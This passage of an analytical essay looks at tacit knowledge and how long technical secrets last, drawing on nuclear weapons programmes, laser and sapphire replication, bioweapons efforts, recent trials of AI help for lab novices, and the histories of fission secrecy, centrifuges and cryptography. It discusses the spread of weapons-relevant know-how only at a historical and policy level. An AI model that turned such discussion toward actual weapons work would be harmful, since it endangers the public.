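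Better computers would also help. By the mid-1990s, computers as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s were easy to buy, and companies sold software developed from the laboratories' own programs. In *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis gives an example from biology of how equipment can replace skill. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first required a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built machines that carry out the method, and users now only have to learn to operate them.

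Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War shows that buying equipment is not enough to build a nuclear weapon. Iraq had money, computers, a thorough collection of published research and a great deal of specialised machinery from Western companies, but after well over a decade it had neither a finished design nor enough nuclear material for one bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame much of this on a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid had also destroyed the programme's reactor in 1981.

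Skilled people could also come from related trades, such as nuclear power and conventional weapons. Dennis points out that the builders of the first bomb had never built one either, but brought skills from elsewhere. Many American physicists of the 1930s, for example, had built their own radios as a hobby and knew how to solder and find faults in a circuit.

The most worrying possibility is that one crude device would take far less work than the well-documented programmes did, since all of them were meant to produce an arsenal. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could make such a device if it obtained the nuclear material. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which concluded that the group would need people with direct experience in several specialities and would still run into serious problems. No group is known to have tried, and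 MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that one could succeed.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had by then tested part of this question in the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967 and was named after whichever country might be next to get the bomb. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design from unclassified information. The laboratory chose three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They did about three person-years of work over two and a half years, and the laboratory's experts judged their design credible.

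The experiment showed that by the mid-1960s public sources contained enough explicit knowledge for good physicists to design a bomb on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention reports that undergraduates at Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also drafted roughly workable designs this way.

But a design on paper leaves out most of the work that the wartime laboratory found hard. The three physicists didn't have to handle dangerous materials, train machinists or discover why a part kept coming out wrong. They later said that when they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment in writing, and experienced weapons staff worked out what would have happened. A real newcomer would have to do the experiment itself, might get a misleading result by doing it badly, and would have no Livermore experts to tell it that its design was good. We can therefore infer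 little from the exercise about how long the same people would have taken to build a device.

### Missing skill or missing material

Nearly every programme in the table above was also producing its own fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. This usually took far more people and money than design did, so the table doesn't measure how long tacit knowledge takes to rebuild. For the same reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to draw any conclusion about how many months or years it takes to design a nuclear weapon.

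If a team designs a weapon while the fissile material is still being produced, and the material takes longer, the designers can learn while they wait, and their inexperience may not delay the weapon at all. Holloway's history suggests that something like this happened in the Soviet Union, which had enough plutonium only a few months before its first test. Fuchs's documents might have saved years of design work but brought that test forward by much less.

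Livermore is the only programme in the table that didn't have to wait for material, because it could draw on the national stock. Its two and a half years are therefore probably the closest available measure of design know-how alone. The figure is still rough, because a more cautious team might have finished sooner by copying a proven weapon, and a foreign team without Los Alamos's files or Livermore's few experienced people would have taken longer.

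Money and machinery don't account for all the time spent producing fissile material. The work also takes skill, as the Iranian engineers found when their centrifuges destroyed themselves. Likewise, if an AI developer's rival lacks both compute and the developer's secret training method, we can't tell from the time the rival takes to catch up how much of the delay was caused by secrecy alone.

### Designers who have never seen a test

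The argument about judgment became a practical concern when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. It had stopped once before, for three years from 1958. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during those years people came to trust their computer programs too much, especially after some senior staff had left. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affects a weapon, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal.

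False confidence grew within three years, even though most of the experienced people were still there. This is probably the study's strongest evidence that designers needed tests to keep their judgment sound. AI developers, by contrast, can try a method on a small model in days, so newcomers to AI can probably acquire judgment much faster, at least about problems that show up in small models.

At a meeting in 1993, current and retired Los Alamos staff worried that people would be too willing to approve untested weapons. Since then the laboratories have found ways to train designers without nuclear tests. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson describes how they got some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and continued underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Both helped them recruit a new generation and understand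 the basic physics better. Yet senior managers told him that the weapons' reliability still ultimately depends on expert judgment. In an earlier essay, *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005), he was gloomier about a profession whose younger members had fewer and fewer chances to practise its central skill.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, questions the idea that tacit knowledge is a stock that designers keep in their heads until they retire. In his account, people in a laboratory negotiate what counts as tacit knowledge and whose judgment matters. If he is right, the amount of unwritten knowledge can change without anyone learning or forgetting anything. Designers who work beside the same colleagues for decades have little reason to write things down, but may find they can record a good deal once those colleagues are about to leave. Losing a generation of designers would then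 be less damaging than MacKenzie and Spinardi feared, provided that designers are asked in time to record what they know.

### How hard it would be to go back

Supporters of nuclear disarmament can use the uninvention argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, and thought that relearning might take long enough for other countries to notice and respond. Carrigan observes that people with tacit knowledge can manage with fewer experiments and less material. A secret programme run by inexperienced people would therefore be harder to hide.

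The same argument casts doubt on the hope that disarmed states could still deter one another by being able to rearm quickly. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes the former American official Christopher Ford, who warned that such a state might find its old skills "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

Dennis doubts that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop anyone who had the resources and the will. He calls it a "show slower" because it causes more early failures, raises costs and lengthens the wait. He thinks the main benefit to other governments is time for diplomacy or sanctions to work. He also reports that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers a specialised skill. If so, this is an exception to Carrigan's finding that successful nuclear states almost never recruit foreigners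 for important work, and it shows how a government might shorten the delay.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the difficulty of rearming as a matter of degree. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country stops making something but keeps the people, equipment and institutions, so it can start again fairly easily. In strong decline, these have scattered or gone, and starting again is much harder, although a country with nuclear power stations or nuclear submarines would have a head start.

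His main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, although nobody had decided to disarm, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers, and the laboratories began to lose experienced staff. The government then acted to stop the decline before it went far, which it could do because much of the system was still there.

Ritchie accepts that a disarmed state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed. He also calls his analysis speculative, because no established nuclear power has disarmed. The closest case is South Africa, which gave up a small arsenal and has not tried to rebuild it.

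## Why published work often cannot be copied

The importance of missing know-how is easier to judge from ordinary laboratory science than from the bomb programmes. If scientists with similar equipment cannot copy a published method, the paper probably left out something they needed.

### A laser that nobody built from the literature

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser from Canada to Britain. Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, liked the case because the laser either worked or didn't, which made success easy to recognise. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

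In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking each one for the names of others. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searches of grant applications and citations turned up no more. He toured all seven and interviewed scientists there, and later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique.

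Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, and the sources included internal reports as well as published articles. The scientists who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a well-informed person who had never built the laser, and both failed.

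He later gave Physics Today an example of what the articles lacked. The wire between a heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge, and the electrode at the top of the laser had to be short. Scientists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, so the wire was too long and their lasers didn't work.

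Written information could also mislead. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it never managed to do. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

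Some of the knowledge missing from the articles was secret rather than tacit. The university laboratories were competing, and scientists admitted to Collins that they withheld information. One said he always told the truth "but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that scientists publish enough to show they have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. The British groups also had little reason to keep working from the articles alone, because they could usually phone someone for help.

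Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and something close to this had happened. The Canadians first ran the laser early in 1968 and kept it classified for two years. Their strongest rivals, a British defence laboratory and a French one, were no more than six months behind them in building a more advanced version, although neither seems to have thought of the simpler one. The laboratories that depended on visits were mainly the smaller university ones.

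### Sapphire crystals from Moscow

Collins (2001) observed a case in which copying took longer, described in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors needed mirrors made from a material with a high quality factor, or Q, which measures how long an object keeps ringing after being struck. Around 1980, a team at Moscow State University measured Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to repeat this, but nobody outside Moscow measured a Q above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

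Collins interviewed the Glasgow group and watched it work that summer. Some of its members had spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist had then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high Q reading. The group then spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging a crystal the visitor had left behind. When the group told him about the trouble, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and after a week of long days the group measured a Q above 100 million.

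To make the measurement, physicists hang the crystal from a thread in a vacuum, set it ringing and time how fast the ringing fades. Any energy that leaks into the thread lowers the reading. The Glasgow group had used piano wire, but the Moscow physicist used a much shorter thread of fine silk. He greased it, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose. He also kept making tiny adjustments for days, whereas the Glasgow group would have accepted the result after a morning.

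Collins sorts what scientists can learn from such visits into five kinds of knowledge:

| Kind | Why a paper lacks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | Author and reader pay attention to different details | The short thread |
| Ostensive | People can demonstrate it but can't put it into words | How much grease is enough |
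| Unrecognised | The author doesn't know that it matters | The short wire in the early lasers |
| Uncognisable | People do it without knowing how | Speaking one's native language |

Collins calls all five kinds tacit, but much of what the Glasgow group learned had either not been written down or been written where nobody noticed it. The Moscow team's own book, published in English in 1985, recommended a film of fat on the thread and suggested pork fat. It also contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, which readers could easily have taken for a rough sketch. Anyone can now read about the silk and the grease in his article, though judging the right amount of grease still takes practice.

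The twenty years between the Moscow measurements and their repetition also overstate how hard the measurements were to repeat. Western groups had been trying for only "some years", and Collins attributes "at least some" of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Western physicists doubted the results. Some wondered whether the Russians had special crystals grown for military use, and the Russians did nothing to correct them. A visit may not have been necessary, because an Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had independently replicated the result using tungsten wire.

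Although the Glasgow group saw no high reading in 1998, the visits did convince its members that the Moscow results were genuine. That confidence kept them going through months of failure. Being told that something is possible helps only people who believe it. A physicist made a similar point to Collins about another laser, which took great patience to start: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

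### Cancer experiments

Collins acknowledged that he chose the laser partly because it suited his argument. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology offers a larger and less selective sample. Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and had completed 50, from 23 papers. They could not design a protocol for any of the 193 from the paper alone, and had to ask the original authors for details. The authors were very helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, but gave no help or never replied for 32 per cent.

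The project dropped many of the 143 unfinished experiments when costs rose or information didn't arrive, so they shouldn't all be counted as failed copies. The figures are also weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because professional laboratories did the work and much of what they asked for was information the original authors could have written down, such as the materials used and the data behind the graphs. Machine-learning papers often omit such details too.

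Some of the original findings may also have been flukes. In the completed experiments, the typical effect was 85 per cent smaller than the one in the original paper. Failing to reproduce a false result doesn't show that a scientist lacks skill. But flukes don't explain a failure to copy a laser that visitors have seen working, or an AI model that the public can use.

### Biological weapons programmes

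If scientists have trouble copying work that other scientists want them to copy, a secret weapons programme should have even more trouble. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made this case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She concluded that results depended heavily on how managers organised their staff. Skill spreads when newcomers work beside experienced staff for years, and secrecy hinders this by keeping teams from sharing what they learn. Even the well-funded and well-staffed Soviet programme could need years to make a process from one site work at another.

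Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) argues that American intelligence analysts concentrated on equipment and published research and paid too little attention to whether anyone had the skill to use them.

The best-known failure is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had money and some trained scientists, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its chemical programme got further, and in 1995 its members killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, attributed the biological failure partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. The group was also badly run, and its leaders gave important work to trusted insiders who weren't always the best qualified.

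Bad management and bad luck are not dependable protection, since a more capable group might avoid both. Danzig and colleagues reached this conclusion too, and compared the risk to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty. The American and Soviet programmes both eventually produced weapons, which also counts against the idea that missing skill stops a determined organisation.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, go further. They argue that basic laboratory skills are enough for the simplest kinds of misuse, so governments shouldn't count on inexperience to prevent it. They base this on their team's combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. Their opinion is informed, but the controlled trials are better evidence of what beginners can do.

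### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

A chatbot might fill in what papers leave out, or help a beginner work out why something failed. By early 2025, AI models were outscoring many specialists on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people at most. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet without AI. The models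 were the best then on sale from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. The participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate effect.

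Other measures favoured AI slightly. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

The participants did best at a task that experts had expected to be hard. Growing living cells takes sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells look healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. In the group without AI, 55.3 per cent succeeded, compared with 68.8 per cent in the group with AI. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Videos can evidently convey some of the knowledge that Collins called ostensive, so learning such a skill may no longer require a visit.

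Many of the failures came from the choice of materials or method and had little to do with manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task, in which they had to choose materials and a method on paper before starting the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of these (41 per cent) succeeded.

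Wrong advice from the AI models was one cause of these errors. Completing this task was the only tracked step at which the AI group did worse than the other group. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger benefit. But the 41 per cent is probably too high for beginners in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

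Nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of similar size with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, still relies on the 2025 trial and contrasts its result with a test on eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The review also describes a system in which AI models direct a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as a person does. If such machines become common, a beginner will need less manual skill.

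Newer models still seem to lack some of an experienced scientist's judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 per cent of the criteria for a good choice (95 per cent interval 34 to 48). Tests with a one-sentence hint showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't seen that it mattered, much as readers of the Moscow team's book overlooked the pork fat. However, the criteria are based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent may score poorly for a different choice that was no worse.

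Laboratory skill is also only one of the obstacles to misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. That would be a serious increase, but much less than fivefold.

### What a failed copy can show

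A group's failure to copy published work shows that the documents were not enough for that group, with the skill and patience it had at the time. It is much weaker evidence of how long a determined group would take. Suppose a group needs a year on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. The chance that it is still failing after three months is e^(−0.25), or about 78 per cent, so even a group that will probably succeed within a year or so should be expected to fail for the first three months.

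Failures by several groups are stronger evidence if the groups failed for different reasons. If five groups build a laser from the same circuit diagram and all make the same wire too long, their five failures are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Most groups also give up early, because they have other things to do or can get help. One British group told Collins that it had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't see why the copy failed, and dropped the project. A company or government that badly wanted the result would have kept going, hired someone, or looked for an adequate substitute. AI agents that can reproduce published research would also make each further attempt cheaper. Even with no teacher and only eight weeks, nine of the 153 beginners in the 2025 trial completed the core tasks, five of them without help from AI.

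## How long governments have kept technical secrets

Government secrets do not always last long, even though scientists can struggle to copy published work. One American secret about codes lasted about sixteen years, but an attempt to hide a discovery in nuclear physics failed within a month. Such dates need careful interpretation, because a rival may learn a secret years before it can use it.

### The physicists' pause

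In March 1939 Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University found that uranium atoms release neutrons when they split. Those neutrons can split more atoms, so a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, began to look possible. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes how Szilard tried to persuade every laboratory outside the dictatorships to keep such results secret. Under his plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them and the laboratories would exchange copies privately.

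Fermi disliked the plan but agreed to go along with the majority, and leading British physicists promised support. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which had independently made the same discovery, refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees had proposed. They also feared losing credit and research money, and a mistaken news release made them think the Americans had already published. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began official research. The Americans had held back their own papers for less than a month.

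A second attempt to restrict publication on fission, in 1940, worked better. Germany was defeating France, and physicists who would have objected a few months earlier now agreed. Weart writes that around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb, dates his proposal to April. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled what American journals printed on fission, without government involvement. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so their authors had less reason to fear losing credit. In April 1946, according to APS News (2024), the editor of the *Physical Review* received a statement that the army wished to relax its restrictions.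 By then some of the papers had waited about six years.

The most valuable result that the Americans held back in 1940 was probably Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Most reactors need a material that does this. Fermi thought hiding the finding was absurd, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German physicists made similar measurements later that year, wrongly concluded that carbon would not work, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Soviet and British physicists also neglected carbon at first.

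Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German officials knew purer carbon might work and rejected it because of the cost, in which case the secret mattered less. Germany still had no working reactor when the war ended in 1945. If the secret did hold for those five years, it held partly because of a German mistake that nobody in America could have counted on.

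### What the missing papers gave away

Attentive readers could infer from the lack of publications that research was being kept secret. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause. This should have interested dozens of American laboratories, but none responded in print. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

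Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, an anniversary note, adds that the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Its reports might have been enough without his letter. But JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a Soviet physicist's recollection that the American silence about the 1940 paper helped convince Moscow that a bomb was under way, so the censorship that hid the results also showed that someone considered them important.

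The time other countries took to test an atomic bomb after the United States is a poor measure of how long the design stayed secret. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949 (4 years later), Britain in 1952 (7), France in 1960 (15) and China in 1964 (19). But Soviet spies had a description of the American bomb in 1945, so the design was secret from the Soviet government for almost no time. France and China spent much of the interval without a serious weapons programme, and then had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium.

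A country gains little by cutting off people who already know the work, as Britain's case shows. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recounts that the McMahon Act, an American law of 1946, denied restricted information even to Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The British carried on alone and had a bomb six years later. The American government had also published a good deal in the Smyth Report of 1945. Physics Today quotes physicists who wrote a book on nuclear physics in 1946 and insisted that any physicist could work out the book's contents from that report and recent journals.

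In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. The Defense Department had predicted eight. Only nine countries have them today, including the few that already had them in 1963 (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). Research on uranium enrichment suggests that secrecy isn't the main reason the number has stayed so low.

### Centrifuges built without help

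American scientists gave up on the gas centrifuge in 1944 because they couldn't get it to work well enough. In *Zippe's Centrifuges*, Wellerstein (2012) retells the history pieced together by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner in the Soviet Union, and several colleagues solved the problems in the early 1950s. The Soviet government released him in 1956, and he went west to sell the idea. In 1958 and 1959 he showed researchers at the University of Virginia how to build the machine, and their progress reports were unclassified.

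In 1960 the United States realised that centrifuges could spread nuclear weapons and tried to make the work secret again. This was too late, because Europeans working outside American control had made the important advances. The know-how had stayed inside the Soviet Union for only about five years before released prisoners carried it out in their memories. Meanwhile, the Americans had lost more than a decade because they believed the centrifuge was impractical, although by Kemp's account the engineering they needed was older than the Second World War.

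Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, for the same research. He concluded that technology stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering and manufacturing became good enough to make a simple centrifuge.

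Summaries of the study differ slightly on how many countries developed centrifuges without outside help. Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* gives thirteen out of twenty, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries obtained centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Most of the countries that developed the technology, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a nuclear weapon. Kemp thinks they were satisfied with having the option, and valued good relations with the United States and other opponents of proliferation more than a bomb.

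Countries can still build centrifuges faster with outside help. In an old study published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the contractor Union Carbide judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small secret plant, but would need help to do it quickly. Pakistan later used technology stolen from a European consortium, and Iran had help from Pakistan. Kemp accepts that export controls make the best centrifuges harder to build, and that they added to the troubles of Libya and perhaps Iraq, which were bad at organising research. His sample consists mainly of countries that succeeded, so although it shows that many could build centrifuges unaided, it doesn't establish that any country could.

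### Two secrets about codes

For most of history, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key secret, which is needed to decode it.

James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thought of non-secret encryption in 1969, according to the textbook chapter *Non-secret encryption*. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the idea came to him in bed and that he proved it possible in a few minutes. He imagined three enormous tables that anybody could own. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x and the message p in the second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient looks up z and k in the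 third table and gets p. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who sees x and z can't work backwards to k or p.

Nobody could build such tables, so Ellis had shown only that the method could exist. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at the agency, made it practical in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, N. The sender encodes a message M as the remainder when M^N is divided by N, and only somebody who knows the two primes can reverse this. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published almost the same method in April 1977. They used M^e instead of M^N, where the recipient chooses e, so Cocks's version is the special case in which e equals N.

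The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had already published the idea of public-key encryption in June 1976. The general idea therefore stayed secret for almost six and a half years after Ellis's first report in January 1970, and the practical method for about three years and five months. A third GCHQ invention, a way for two people to agree on a key in public, stayed secret for even less time. Malcolm Williamson wrote it up in August 1976, some time after he thought of it, and Diffie and Hellman published the same method that November.

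There is no good evidence of a leak. Diffie first heard hints of GCHQ's secret work in the early 1980s, but GCHQ said nothing officially until December 1997. It then released its papers only as web pages. One historian called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" because nobody could check them against the originals. Still, Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie and other leading cryptographers accept GCHQ's claim.

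The agency gained little from its head start. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that its staff understood the mathematics but not its significance. Armies hand out keys down a chain of command and seldom need to write to strangers, as businesses constantly do. Williamson had also come to doubt the whole theory and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. He could ask only colleagues with clearance, whereas an academic could have asked any expert in the world. Campbell adds that an American designer of systems for verifying arms treaties first read about the idea in *Scientific American* and started work on it immediately.

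The other secret lasted much longer. Around 1974 a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the American government adopted in 1977. The team knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and studies how the difference changes inside the cipher. The attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key because the key cancels out. If a cipher combines each of two inputs, a and b, with the same key k by the "exclusive or" operation ⊕, then (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

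IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack and published the whole algorithm, but after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, it kept its design reasons secret. Some outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that disclosing the reasons would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Parts of the idea became public in 1988, and Sean Murphy, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method from 1990 onwards.

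Coppersmith was on the IBM team, so he is not a neutral source, but the cipher's resistance to the attack supports his account. Biham and Shamir found that their attack would need about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which made it impractical. A cipher designed without knowledge of the attack would probably have been weaker.

This secret lasted about sixteen years, roughly five times as long as Cocks's method, although outsiders independently discovered both. The most likely reason is that computer networks gave academics an obvious use for public-key encryption, while few people outside intelligence agencies were trying to break ciphers in the 1970s. Outsiders had the full design of the IBM cipher all that time, and some worked out several of its design rules, but nobody published the attack those rules were meant to stop.

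### Eleven thousand secret patents

The American patent office's secrecy orders provide a much larger sample than single cases, which are weak evidence of what usually happens. From July 1940 the office could order an inventor to keep an application secret. It issued about 11,200 such orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one patent application in 25, and a much higher share in fields such as radar and cryptography. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

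Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives and compared them with 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. To test whether the inventions had stayed secret, he took 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war and tracked their use in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, writers used the words from secret patents no more than the others, but from 1945 they used them much more. Words from the patents left open showed no comparable jump in the books. Gross gives "radar" and "penicillin" as examples, and concludes that the policy worked.

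The secrecy orders probably did keep the inventions out of print, but an enemy's engineers may still have had similar devices under other names. An American who independently made a secret invention and tried to patent it would also have received an order. Gross's data show that secrets could last up to five years, but not how much longer they would have lasted if the government hadn't cancelled the orders.

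The secrecy also slowed American inventors. A patent filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months, so Gross compared earlier secret patents with later ones, measuring each group against open patents of the same type and year. Among firms without government research contracts, the later patents, which were secret for less time, were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by another patent. The gap came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Inventors who missed an idea during the war apparently didn't catch up on it, but the idea wasn't forgotten. Some small firms that received many secrecy orders stopped patenting in the affected fields, and the effect was still visible in 1960.

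### Would somebody else have found it?

GCHQ lost its secret because other people had the same idea. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas thought such independent discovery was normal. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) they listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 three and 17 four. He suspected that most discoveries would have several discoverers if researchers did not stop when someone else published first.

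Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, noticed that chance alone could produce Merton's numbers. If one person on average makes each possible discovery, and everyone works independently, the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery is e^(−1)/k!. Out of 1,000 possible discoveries, 184 would have two discoverers, 61 would have three and 15 would have four, which is close to what Merton counted. On the same assumptions, if somebody makes a discovery and hides it, the chance that at least one other person will make it too is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. The fit is weak evidence for this model, since Price could choose the total of 1,000 to match Merton's counts, and the model does not predict how long the other person would take.

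The usual objection is that many of the listed discoveries were not the same. Ogburn and Thomas's entry for the steamboat covers several inventors whose boats worked in quite different ways. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in the 1960s that such entries name a class of machine rather than an invention. Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen men credited with discovering the conservation of energy and found that no two had said quite the same thing.

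This is a serious problem for a historian who wants to show that discoveries are inevitable. It matters less to someone trying to keep a secret, because the loose matches on the list are often adequate substitutes. For example, a rival who wants to travel upriver can use any steamboat that works. Cocks's method also passes the strict test, because it is a special case of the method published in 1977.

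### Machines that resist copying

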